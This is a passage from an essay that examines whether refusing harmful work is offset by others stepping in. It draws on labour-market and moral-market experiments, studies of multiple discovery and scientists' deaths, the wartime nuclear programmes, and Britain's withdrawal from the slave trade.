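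A wage premium suggests that workers' reluctance makes the industry somewhat smaller, because employers create fewer jobs when wages are higher. If the elasticity of their demand for workers is 0.5, a 10% premium means about 5% fewer jobs than if nobody minded the work. But this is the combined effect of everyone's reluctance, and it is little help in predicting what happens when one more person refuses.

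The Swiss figures do not show how easily firms that pay a wage premium can replace people, because two firms can pay the same premium and have different offsets. Suppose two weapons firms both pay 10% above the normal wage and both have a demand elasticity of 0.5. Near the first firm, thousands of qualified people would work there for exactly that premium, so it can replace anyone who leaves without raising pay, and its offset is close to 100%. Near the second, almost everyone willing to work for a 10% premium already does, and raising pay by another 1% would attract only 0.5% more workers, so its offset is 50%.

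### Who takes the job instead

Schneider and colleagues also set up small labour markets in a laboratory, where they could see who refused a job and who took it instead. They first had 240 participants play a game in which lying earned them money at others' expense. About a quarter lied, and the rest can be called scrupulous. The participants then competed in groups of six for paid jobs as advisers. In some markets the advice was harmless. In others, the adviser had to recommend, as the best of ten options, the one that would reduce a donation for treating children with malaria.

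Scrupulous participants applied for the harmful job 62% of the time, compared with 91% for other participants. About a fifth of the scrupulous participants never applied, although they could see others earning good money each round. The harmful job paid CHF 2.58 more on average than jobs in the harmless markets, where pay settled at about CHF 3. Even so, fewer than four harmful jobs were filled in an average round, about 1.2 fewer than in the harmless markets.

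The participants who had lied did not make up any of this shortfall. Each did about 0.81 jobs a round in the harmful markets and 0.83 in the harmless ones, according to the paper's estimates. The offset was roughly zero largely because of how the experiment worked. Each person could do at most two jobs a round, and the second cost them more than twice as much as the first. Newcomers also could not enter the market, whereas a real arms company can advertise in another city.

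In a second experiment, with 354 participants, no job could go unfilled. The harmful job now involved spreading a false statement about gun violence and moving money from a gun safety charity to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. There were four such jobs in each round, and everyone knew that if too few people wanted them, the computer would do the remaining ones. Anyone who took the job could also give up CHF 0.20 of their pay to move CHF 0.40 instead of CHF 0.60. A participant who cared only about results should therefore have taken the job and moved the smaller amount.

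Many scrupulous participants stayed out of the harmful job anyway. Their employment rate in it was 21.5 percentage points lower than that of participants who had lied in the earlier game. One person left the experiment and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not affect the donations. People evidently refuse such work partly because they don't want to be the one who does it, so they may keep refusing even when they are certain someone will replace them.

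The people who replaced them were, on average, less willing to give up pay for the better outcome. Scrupulous participants did so in 40% of cases and the others in 16%. These rates combine the harmful job with a similar job that did good, but if they held for the harmful job alone, replacing a scrupulous worker with an unscrupulous one would have increased the money moved by about 9%. This is a small-scale version of the problem in Williams's story about George the chemist, whose rival would do the job more zealously.

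However, workers gave up pay for the better outcome 17 percentage points more often in the harmful job than in the one that did good, which Schneider and colleagues had not expected. Higher pay may partly explain this, since people who earn more can more easily afford to be generous, and some workers may have wanted to make amends. Some people who accept contested work still care about its effects, but how much harm they can prevent depends on how much freedom their employer gives them.

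### Why 80,000 Hours changed its view

In 2015, 80,000 Hours publicly backed away from how its early career advice had used the substitution claim. Its founders had introduced the idea to correct the belief that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves 100 extra lives. But some people used it to dismiss the harm done by a job, and some readers decided against working for a good charity because they thought someone else would do the work just as well.

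Todd, who wrote the 2015 article, was particularly worried about the people put off charity work. 80,000 Hours had helped persuade them that they would make little difference, and some may have turned down valuable work, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. In an earlier comment on Ben Kuhn's essay *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Todd had denied that the organisation ever told people their direct impact in a harmful career was zero. In the 2015 article, he conceded that the organisation had come close to saying this. He explained that a full account of what happens after someone declines a job was too complicated to present, and that the simple version was sometimes misleading.

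80,000 Hours still relied on the idea when it recommended some well-paid jobs to people who would give away much of their salary, because the next person in the job would probably not donate the money. But it now advised people to give more weight to whether they were unusually good at the work, since such people are harder to replace in both helpful and harmful jobs.

The article also says that when someone turns down a skilled job, employers often leave it unfilled because they can't find a suitable substitute. Its only evidence, or nearly so, is what organisations say about how hard it is to hire. In the German study, small firms soon replaced most of the workers they lost, which suggests that leaving jobs unfilled is not typical. But the average worker in that study had the equivalent of an apprenticeship, and the article may well be right about specialists whom only a few people could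 replace.

### Firms with no fixed number of posts

Kuhn gives another reason why a job might go unfilled. The firm may never have had a set number of jobs to fill. His example is Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people who want to earn money to give away, which he says hires every applicant who is good enough. If one of them declines, the firm has already made offers to all the other good applicants, so it ends up with one fewer employee and the offset is zero.

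An economist might expect such a firm to raise pay or spend more on recruitment until it had all the people it could use. Kuhn replies that technical talent may be so scarce that higher pay would bring in few extra people, and that a very profitable firm can afford to hire inefficiently for a long time. He admits his evidence is anecdotal, drawn from his own experience in software and finance.

A commenter named Paul objects that the firm must have set its standard somehow. Trading firms compete for a limited number of profitable trades. If many good traders left the industry, more would be available, and firms would profit from hiring people who had previously fallen just short. The standard would drop a little and firms would replace some of the people who left, much as the ordinary supply and demand formula predicts. To people inside the firm, it would still look as though everyone good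 enough got an offer.

Kuhn's point is convincing for a single firm over the next year or two, and Paul's objection is convincing for a whole industry over a long period. Someone who turns down a job at Jane Street probably does leave it one person short for a while. The replacement may come later and at a different firm, where neither Jane Street nor the person who declined would notice it.

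## Scientists and research programmes that drop out

A discovery has to be made only once, so if one team abandons a problem and another solves it, the world gets the same knowledge, only later. The substitution claim is therefore more plausible for science than for most other work. Sociologists defended a version of it long before philosophers took it up.

### Discoveries made more than once

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace independently arrived at evolution by natural selection. According to INSEAD Knowledge, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922, though critics said the list was vague about what counted as the same discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 cases, and in 1961 he argued that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (reproduced in the University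 of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). If Merton was right, a discovery with a single author is usually one that other scientists were also pursuing but abandoned when they saw the published paper.

The eighteenth-century English physicist Henry Cavendish provides something close to a test, because he kept many of his results to himself. Other scientists rediscovered them without his help, which supports Merton, but some of the rediscoveries took a long time. Cavendish worked out how electric current depends on voltage in 1781, and Georg Ohm published what is now called Ohm's law in 1827, so the offset eventually reached 100%, after a delay of 46 years.

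*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes a genius as equivalent to many lesser scientists, who would between them have made the same discoveries. On this view, great scientists still matter, because losing one could delay many discoveries at once, even though others would eventually make them.

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), a much larger study, also concludes that breakthroughs are inevitable. Li and colleagues examined 12,564 influential papers that had each displaced an earlier one, meaning that later scientists tended to cite the new paper without the old. They treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiples, and found that these came in groups, some of them large. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, each reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the mid-1930s. But two papers can displace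 the same predecessor without making the same discovery. Li and colleagues also accept that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen, and someone deciding whether to withdraw mostly wants to know about the timing.

### The cases that leave no trace

None of this shows how often a scientist who gives up is replaced. When two teams reach the same result, they publish two papers and often quarrel in public, so people notice, as they did when rival AI companies announced matching results in 2026. If the only team near a result gives up, nothing is published and no list can include the case. Michaël Bikard, who studies simultaneous discovery, explains in London Business School's *What makes your ideas succeed?* that researchers never see the opportunities everybody missed.

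Merton wrote that we know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He warned that if funders supported only one or two groups to avoid duplication, a solution might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, built a more systematic list by automatically searching for pairs of papers that other scientists regularly cite in the same bracket. The list contains 10,927 pairs from a database of 29.3 million papers, so fewer than one paper in a thousand has a known twin. This rate is not reliable either, because the method can detect twins only among papers with enough citations.

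Calculating a rate requires a record of every project, including unpublished ones, and structural biology nearly has one. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive that keeps it hidden until publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the archive to find races in which a second team had uploaded its structure before the first team's became public, so neither could have copied the other. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

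In those races the replacement was very close behind. A team in California uploaded the structure of one enzyme complex on 27 March 2013, and a team in Leiden uploaded nearly the same structure a week later. The archive released the first in June and the second in August, so without the California team the structure would have become public about nine weeks later than it did.

For the other 95% of projects, the archive records no rival at the same stage. Some may have had rivals a year or two behind who changed course when the winner published, or who would have started later if the protein had stayed unsolved. So 5% is a lower limit on the share of projects that had a substitute, and it is little help in estimating how long the rest would have been delayed.

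Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews this and several other attempts to measure the rate, and suggests that a typical academic project has a 2–3% chance of losing a race to publication. If the chance that another author takes up an abandoned idea is the same each year, as the simplest race model assumes, the waits are very long.

| Yearly chance that someone else publishes | Chance that nobody has after 5 years | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Average wait |
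|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 50 years |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 33 years |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 10 years |

The bottom row is Clancy's illustration of an important problem, with more people working on it. There is good evidence that important problems attract more people. Many more teams work on proteins whose known features suggest that a paper about them will be widely cited. In one dataset, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the discoveries most at risk are those whose importance nobody recognises in advance. If a scientist stops pursuing one of them, there may be no one else looking for it.

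Scientists are poor judges of how close their rivals are. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton argued that researchers' anxiety about priority showed that others were close behind them. But when Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, they put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, whereas the archive shows about 3%. The biologists also thought the loser would receive 59% fewer citations than the winner, when the actual difference was 21%.

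Wars also offer evidence, because they cut scientists off from discoveries they would otherwise have learned about. If everyone was about to find the same things, isolated groups should have kept finding them in parallel. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the titles of papers on the two sides became less alike with each year of fighting. Military needs may explain part of this. The Cold War had a similar effect in mathematics. Clancy quotes the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

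### When a leading scientist dies

Studies of scientists' deaths avoid the selection problem because they start from the loss and then look for a replacement. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin, 2010) examined the unexpected deaths of 112 eminent life scientists. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. This decline doesn't establish a net loss, because the study followed only people who had worked with the dead scientists. UC San Diego reported at the time that the researchers suspected other groups might be growing as the collaborators' groups shrank.

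In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined 452 star scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. For each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life, they used a library algorithm to find all the papers with similar content, and treated these as a subfield. The subfields were small, averaging around 76 papers when the star died. The researchers then matched the 3,076 subfields that lost a star with 31,142 others whose star, of similar age and standing, was still alive, and compared the changes in the number of papers published each year.

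| Who wrote the papers | Share of the subfield before the death | Change after the death |
|---|---|---|
| The star's former collaborators | About 11% | −20.7% |
| Everyone else | About 89% | +8.6% |
| Both groups together | 100% | +5.2% |

By the fifth year, extra papers from people who had never worked with the star fully made up for those the collaborators no longer wrote. The net effect on the whole subfield was a rise of 5.2%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 11%, so the total probably did not shrink much, if at all.

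These counts leave out the star's own papers, which also stopped. If a star had written 5 papers for every 100 by other people, a 5.2% rise in the others' output would replace all of the star's papers. If the star had written 10, it would replace about half. Given the margin of error, anything from no replacement to more than full replacement is possible.

The replacement papers dealt with the subfield's central topics but drew on ideas from outside it. Papers citing nothing from the subfield rose in number by about 14%, while papers citing it did not increase. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Judged by citations, their work was also unusually good. Among scientists who had not collaborated with the star, the number of papers in the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

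Azoulay and colleagues think that these outsiders had stayed away because they preferred not to challenge a famous scientist. Few of the stars could have blocked newcomers directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on the committees that award federal grants and only three had edited journals. Entry by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, and by about 4%, which is not statistically significant, after the deaths of the others. If their explanation is right, a scientist's presence can hold back people who would replace them, and an observer who counted active rivals beforehand would underestimate how far others would offset the loss.

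The study does not show that science gains when eminent people leave it. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) say that stars are very unlikely to be a net negative for progress, and argue only that they tend to dominate their fields a little too long. The study also does not measure what the newcomers' previous fields lost. Azoulay and his colleagues caution against applying the result to sciences organised differently, such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few very large teams do most of the work. Outsiders would find it far harder to start publishing there than in a field such as yeast genetics.

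### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings in German university departments. A law of 7 April 1933 let the Nazi government dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from universities. Some departments lost many people and others none, for reasons unrelated to how well their research was going. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed the buildings of some departments.

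Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings and equipment. Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still behind when the data end in 1980, nearly half a century after the dismissals.

The universities hired replacements, but they were weaker scientists, which helps to explain why the loss lasted. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than the average dismissal, and Waldinger calls stars key to a department's output. Yet in a separate paper, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found no sign that scientists who kept their posts became less productive when department colleagues were dismissed. The damage therefore came mainly from losing the dismissed scientists and replacing them with weaker ones.

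This looks like the opposite of what happened in American life science, where outsiders filled the gap within five years. The results differ partly because Waldinger measured the output of departments, and a department can fall behind permanently while its subject flourishes elsewhere. Many of the dismissed scientists went abroad and kept working. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, found that patents by American inventors rose by 31% in the fields of the chemists who had emigrated. Much of Germany's loss was therefore a transfer, and the offset was much higher for the world than for a German university.

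A scientist who retires on principle takes their knowledge out of use, whereas one who resigns and joins a rival institution takes it there, as in the German case. A result from the 1930s may also not fully apply today. In a summary for LSE, Waldinger notes that research now depends much more on expensive equipment. In fields where it does, losing a laboratory might matter more than it did then, and losing a scientist who has no laboratory might matter less.

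### American limits on stem-cell funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which scientists obtain by destroying embryos, to cell lines that already existed. Researchers could still use private or state money for new lines, so the United States withdrew only partly.

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) followed the later papers that built on the field's main discoveries. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that American scientists published 35–40% fewer such papers than they would have without the restriction. Most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003. American research then recovered, led by scientists at elite universities and those with partners abroad.

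Most of the replacement took place within the United States, among researchers who could find other money or use a foreign colleague's laboratory. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004, partly in response to the federal limits. Scientists at less wealthy universities had fewer options, so the restriction affected who did the work for longer than it affected the total amount.

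The 35–40% figure describes American papers. It doesn't show how many of the missing papers were replaced by work from scientists in Britain, Israel or Singapore, so it can't give a worldwide offset. A ban that also covered private money would probably have caused a larger and longer loss, because it would have closed the route through which most of the recovery came.

The direction of research changed too. In November 2007 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto and James Thomson's in Wisconsin announced on the same day that they had each turned ordinary human cells into cells very like embryonic ones without using embryos. Objections to destroying embryos were one reason to look for such a method. The American limits may have strengthened that incentive, but Yamanaka was working in Japan, and no one has shown that the discovery would have come later without the limits.

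### The German bomb

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the German army began a uranium research programme the following year. Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, joined because they believed Germany would otherwise get one first. This was a high-stakes version of the substitution claim, with Nazi Germany as the substitute.

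Germany did not come close to building a bomb. Walker (1989), in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power*, argues that German and American research was at a similar stage until about the end of 1941. The United States then expanded its work to an industrial scale. The German army decided in early 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the programme. The physicists kept trying to build a reactor, but in the spring of 1945 Werner Heisenberg's group, working in a cellar in Haigerloch, had still not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, more than two years after Enrico Fermi's team did so in Chicago in December 1942.

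Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), argued that Heisenberg deliberately held back Germany's nuclear programme. If he did, this was a withdrawal that no one made up for. Most historians doubt that he did. British intelligence secretly recorded Heisenberg and nine colleagues in captivity when they heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news and greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb needed. The Nazi dismissals had driven out some of the people who might have corrected this mistake, including Otto Frisch, who had left Hamburg and in 1940 worked out with Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham that a small amount of uranium would do.

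The Americans' fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, when they knew only that Germany had excellent physicists, a supply of uranium and a head start. By late 1944 they had much less reason for it. That November, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German programme was still at an early stage. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, learned around then that the Germans had given up on a bomb, and he left the project in December. Hardly anyone followed him. The project tested its first bomb seven months later, and there is no sign that his absence delayed it, as one would expect in a programme with thousands of staff and almost unlimited money.

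The Soviet Union was another rival, though few of the scientists had been thinking about it when they joined. It tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. But it had help from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who passed on details of the American design, and its leaders made the project urgent only after Hiroshima had shown that such a weapon worked. If the United States had never built a bomb, the Soviet one would almost certainly have come later than 1949. An American withdrawal would therefore have delayed the first bomb by at least four years, unless some other country had stepped in.

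### Fermi's graphite measurements

Scientists can also keep working but withhold what they find. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. The two main candidates were graphite, which is cheap, and heavy water, which in 1940 came almost entirely from one plant in Norway. That year Fermi, then at Columbia University, measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and found it would probably work. His colleague Leo Szilard urged him to keep the result secret. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed.

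In January 1941 Walther Bothe, one of Germany's best experimental physicists, made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. His sample was almost certainly impure, and even a trace of boron can spoil the result. Szilard knew this and had pressed American manufacturers for purer graphite. The German programme relied on heavy water instead and was short of it for the rest of the war, especially after Norwegian saboteurs and American bombers attacked the plant that produced it in 1943.

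The usual account is that Germany failed to get a reactor because Fermi did not publish his graphite measurement. Had he published, Bothe would have seen that a respected physicist had found a much lower figure, and would probably have looked for the error in his own. This would make the graphite result a rare documented case in which withholding knowledge slowed a rival working on the same problem. The case also counts against any simple version of Merton's theory, because a very able scientist asked the same question within a year and got the wrong answer.

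Walker gives reasons to think that the silence mattered less. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that boron could explain Bothe's result and told the army. Officials decided that making sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much when heavy water seemed adequate. If they already knew that graphite might work, they would have learned little from Fermi's paper, although a confirmed measurement might have been more persuasive than Hanle's warning. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have had to run large reactors for long enough to make plutonium, extract it and design a weapon, all under Allied bombing and without the money that the army had declined to ask for. Publication might have brought a German reactor forward by a year or more, but it probably would not have led to a German bomb.

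In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on fission and noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded that they were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one too.

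## Whether one refusal leads others to refuse or to step in

Holding back can spur a rival on, as Flerov's letter to Stalin showed. It can also persuade others to hold back, which Glover thought possible and Williams doubted. The offset depends partly on which of these happens, and an elasticity estimated from ordinary price changes does not capture such reactions. Economists have run experiments on how people behave when they believe that others will do the harmful thing anyway.

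### Mice, money and groups of eight

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered participants €10 to have a healthy young mouse gassed. When people decided alone, 45.9% took the money. In a market where buyers and sellers bargained over a sum that they received only if the mouse died, the figure was 75.9%.

But a market changes several things at once. Traders share the decision with a partner, watch others trade and may expect a competitor to make the deal if they don't. In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2013) argued that the results support the opposite conclusion about markets and morals. Another objection is that people in the market decided repeatedly, while those on their own decided once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir later found that the gap disappeared when both groups repeated the decision.

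Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the belief in replacement more directly. In one condition, each of 124 people decided the fate of one mouse, and 46.0% chose €10 and the mouse's death. In the other, 128 people decided in groups of eight without knowing what the rest of their group was doing. Each could take €10, and if even one of them did, all eight of the group's mice died. Anyone who expected another member to take the money could reason that refusing would save nothing. In these groups 58.6% took it, and every group lost its mice. (The laboratory that bred the mice would otherwise have gassed them all, which participants learned only afterwards.)

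The difference between 46.0% and 58.6% is only just statistically significant, but a second experiment produced a larger difference. Participants could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation. When the groups repeated the experiment, knowing that their first donation had failed, the share rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

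Participants who thought their choice was likely to matter were less selfish, and most greatly overestimated that likelihood. In the first round of the charity experiment, the chance that all seven other members would give was about 0.2%. As participants' beliefs became more accurate, they gave less.

In a third version, members of a group decided one after another and could see the earlier choices. About 32% took the money when nobody before them had, compared with about 95% once somebody had. By then a refusal could no longer save the donation, so this isn't simple imitation. Only two of the 30 groups kept their donation in the first round.

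### When anyone can take the whole trade

In most real markets, a competitor can take over any amount of business that someone else turns down. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, reproduced this in an experiment with five buyers and five sellers. Each trade earned the two traders money and cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The early trades were profitable, but the last ones gave the pair only €0.20 to share.

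| How much each person could trade | Trades made, as a share of what purely selfish traders would make | People who tried to make the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three of the 15 units | 78.3% | 32% |
| All 15 units | 99% | 83% |

When traders were limited to one or three units, a trader who held back reduced the total traded. Without a limit, another trader could make every trade that a scrupulous one refused, and others made up for close to 100% of the refused trades.

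This result came from widespread trading, not from a few unscrupulous people doing all of it. Even among traders who had earlier shown above-average concern for the donations, 72% tried to make the least profitable trades. When Ziegler and colleagues formed groups from people with middling levels of concern, leaving out the most selfish, the groups still made 99.8% of the possible trades.

The experimenters also changed how many others people expected to take part. Before one of the late trades, some participants saw figures from an earlier session in which many people had been active at that point, and others saw figures from a session in which nobody had. The first group expected about 7.3 of the other nine traders to take part, and the second about 3.6. Among those who had to move first, 70% of the first group tried to trade, compared with 44% of the second. Both groups faced the same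 rules and profits, so the belief that others would act made people more likely to act themselves.

### When a social norm blocks the excuse

A strong norm against an action might stop people from excusing it on the grounds that someone else will do it. Bartling and Özdemir's experiments in *The limits to moral erosion in markets* tested whether people act more selfishly when someone else could take the same selfish action instead. The 2017 working paper reported that a possible replacement made no difference where a norm classed the action as immoral, but made people more inclined to act selfishly where no such norm existed. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) say only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

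The UNICEF experiment seems to contradict even this. Its participants judged cancelling a donation for €1 to be, on average, at least "somewhat socially inappropriate", and they judged it about as harshly after the unlimited market as after the restricted ones, but they still broke the norm. The norm may have been too mild to restrain them, or it may have influenced them less as they watched one another trade. Neither set of experiments shows which explanation is correct.

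Outside the laboratory the effect looks smaller. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, asked 2,369 Germans to choose between a cheap flight from Munich to Paris and a more expensive train journey. For some of them, real money or a real payment for carbon reductions was at stake. Telling people that someone else might take the seat raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points. The same argument had no detectable effect on whether they bought apples shipped from New Zealand. Telling people that the seat might stay empty raised the share choosing the flight by 12.1 points, even though an empty seat means that nobody has replaced them, so some people may welcome any excuse.

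Holzmann's (2026) doctoral dissertation found that making consumers replaceable increased the total harm they caused. The increase came from other people stepping in, not from consumers behaving worse because they expected to be replaced. This suggests that believing one will be replaced doesn't always change one's behaviour.

### How a belief in replacement can make itself true

Suppose a weapons project needs four engineers and only ten people are qualified. All ten would prefer the project not to happen, and each will take a job only if they expect the project to find four engineers without them.

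If each engineer expects the other nine to apply, all ten apply and the project goes ahead. Any one of them could truthfully say that refusing would change nothing, because nine candidates would remain. Six refusals would still leave the four engineers the project needs, but a seventh would leave it one short. If each instead expects the others to refuse, nobody applies, and that expectation is also correct.

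| Number who refuse | Engineers the project can hire | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 4 | None |
| 7 | 3 | One post empty |
| 8 | 2 | Two posts empty |
| 10 | 0 | No staff |

The substitution claim can therefore be true or false of the same ten people, with the same preferences, depending on what they expect of each other. If one of them refuses, any of the other nine can take the job, but no one can replace them if all ten refuse. A survey showing that all ten were willing to take the job would not show how many were willing only because they thought the rest were.

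This works only if fewer than four people would take the job whatever the others did. If four would, the project can be staffed regardless of what the other six believe. Anyone who hopes a refusal will spread therefore needs to estimate how many people would do the work regardless and compare that with the number required.

In the mouse experiment, one person in a group of eight was enough to have all the group's mice killed. Falk and colleagues estimate from participants' choices and stated beliefs that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. If that is right, a group of eight had about a 47% chance of containing no such person. Nearly half the groups would then have saved their mice if everyone had chosen as they would have alone, but none did. The 8.9% comes from a model, so the true figure could be quite different, but some of the mice probably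 died because participants expected them to die anyway.

People can escape this trap only if they learn what the others intend. Falk and colleagues give the example of a citizen who wants to buy an illegal permit and needs to find just one corrupt official. Officials turn down bribes in private, so the honest ones never learn how many of their colleagues are honest too. In the example of the ten engineers, a public refusal would help a little. A pledge that took effect only once seven people had signed would help more, because nobody would give up a job for nothing. A joint EU or UN arms embargo has a similar advantage over a lone refusal to sell.

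### Britain leaves the slave trade

In the last quarter of the eighteenth century, British ships carried more captives across the Atlantic than those of any other country. When Parliament began to debate abolition in 1789, opponents argued that France and other rivals would take over whatever trade Britain gave up. William Pitt, the prime minister, replied in 1792 that other countries could use the same argument to keep trading, citing Britain as the largest trader. Parliament banned the trade in March 1807, and the last legal British voyages ended early the next year.

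The Slave Voyages database, which historians have compiled from the records of about 36,000 voyages, includes estimates of how many captives each country's ships took from Africa. The table gives these estimates in thousands.

| Flag | 1776–1800 | 1801–25 | 1826–50 | 1851–66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 749 | 284 | 0 | 0 |
| Portugal and Brazil | 673 | 1,161 | 1,300 | 9 |
| Spain | 6 | 168 | 401 | 216 |
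| France | 433 | 136 | 68 | 0 |
| United States | 67 | 110 | 2 | Under 1 |
| Netherlands and Denmark | 80 | 19 | Under 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2,009 | 1,877 | 1,771 | 226 |
| Yearly average | 80 | 75 | 71 | 14 |

Opponents of abolition were largely right that other countries' ships would make up for Britain's withdrawal from the slave trade. British ships carried 749,000 captives in 1776–1800 and none in 1826–50. The ships of all other countries together carried 511,000 more in the later period than in the earlier one, an apparent offset of 68%. But France, the rival that opponents of abolition feared most, carried far fewer captives than before. Spain had almost no slaving fleet of its own in 1800, because foreign ships, many of them British, had supplied its colony of Cuba. When Britain and the United States both banned the trade, merchants in Cuba and Spain built up a fleet.

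Britain also closed its own colonies to new captives, so it withdrew as a buyer as well as a carrier, and foreign ships could not lawfully take captives to Jamaica instead. But *British Abolition and Its Impact on Slave Prices Along the Atlantic Coast of Africa* (Lovejoy and Richardson, 1995) found that prices on the African coast fell sharply after 1807, which made it cheaper for traders supplying Brazil and Cuba to buy more people. This is the market formula in reverse, with other buyers replacing the one that left.

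The 68% figure is rough and could be too high or too low. Demand in Brazil and Cuba was growing anyway, partly because the revolution in Haiti had destroyed the world's largest sugar industry and planters elsewhere were expanding to replace it. Some of the extra Portuguese and Spanish voyages would have happened even if Britain had stayed in the trade, so the true offset was lower. But British treaties and patrols were already obstructing other countries' ships in 1826–50, and without them the offset would have been higher. The French trade had also collapsed, so Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish ships were replacing more than the British trade. They replaced about 81% of what all the other countries had stopped carrying.

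### Treaties, patrols and gunboats

Britain then spent 60 years trying to stop the countries that had replaced it. It paid Spain £400,000 under an 1817 treaty that banned the Spanish slave trade from 1820, and it paid Portugal to give up the trade north of the equator. Both let the British navy search their ships. Brazil, newly independent, agreed in 1826 to a ban that took effect in 1830. For years these agreements had little effect. Brazilian officials mostly ignored the ban, and slavers could escape punishment if they had no captives on board when the navy inspected them. An 1835 treaty with Spain let the navy seize even ships without captives if they carried shackles or other slaving equipment, and Parliament later authorised seizures of Portuguese and Brazilian ships without their governments' consent.

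The Royal Navy captured around 1,600 slave ships and freed about 150,000 people between 1808 and the 1860s, but most slavers got through. The trade fell most when Britain forced Brazil to act. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and seized or burned slave ships. Brazil passed a new law against the trade that September and this time enforced it. According to British Foreign Office figures, the number of enslaved people arriving in Brazil fell from about 54,000 in 1849 to about 3,300 in 1851.

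Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to the navy. Brazil had just imported unusually large numbers of captives, many people blamed slave ships for an outbreak of yellow fever, and some politicians feared a revolt. But earlier fears of revolt had not led Brazil to enforce its ban, and the timing suggests the attacks on its harbours at least brought the decision forward.

The yearly averages give a rough idea of how much the withdrawal achieved without this coercion. The Atlantic trade fell from about 80,000 captives a year in 1776–1800 to 71,000 in 1826–50, and then to 14,000 in 1851–66. About six-sevenths of the fall came after 1850, more than 40 years after Britain withdrew. Even the small early decline was partly due to the treaties and patrols.

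Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income each year from 1808 to 1867 and led to about 5,000 British deaths. They argue that the campaign lasted mainly because successive governments needed the support of religious reformers in Parliament. Other governments seldom followed Britain's example unless they were paid or pressured.

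The withdrawal still mattered later, because Britain could hardly have demanded that other countries give up the slave trade while leading it. It also changed what British people wanted from their rivals. Planters in Jamaica who could no longer buy captives had a reason to want Cuban and Brazilian planters cut off too. When a peace treaty in 1814 allowed France to continue the trade for five more years, about 750,000 people in Britain signed petitions against it.

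The slave trade to Cuba lasted longest, partly because slavers could fly the American flag and the United States refused to let the British navy search its ships. Abraham Lincoln's government agreed to searches in 1862, and the trade ended about five years later.

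## Conditions for full, partial and no substitution

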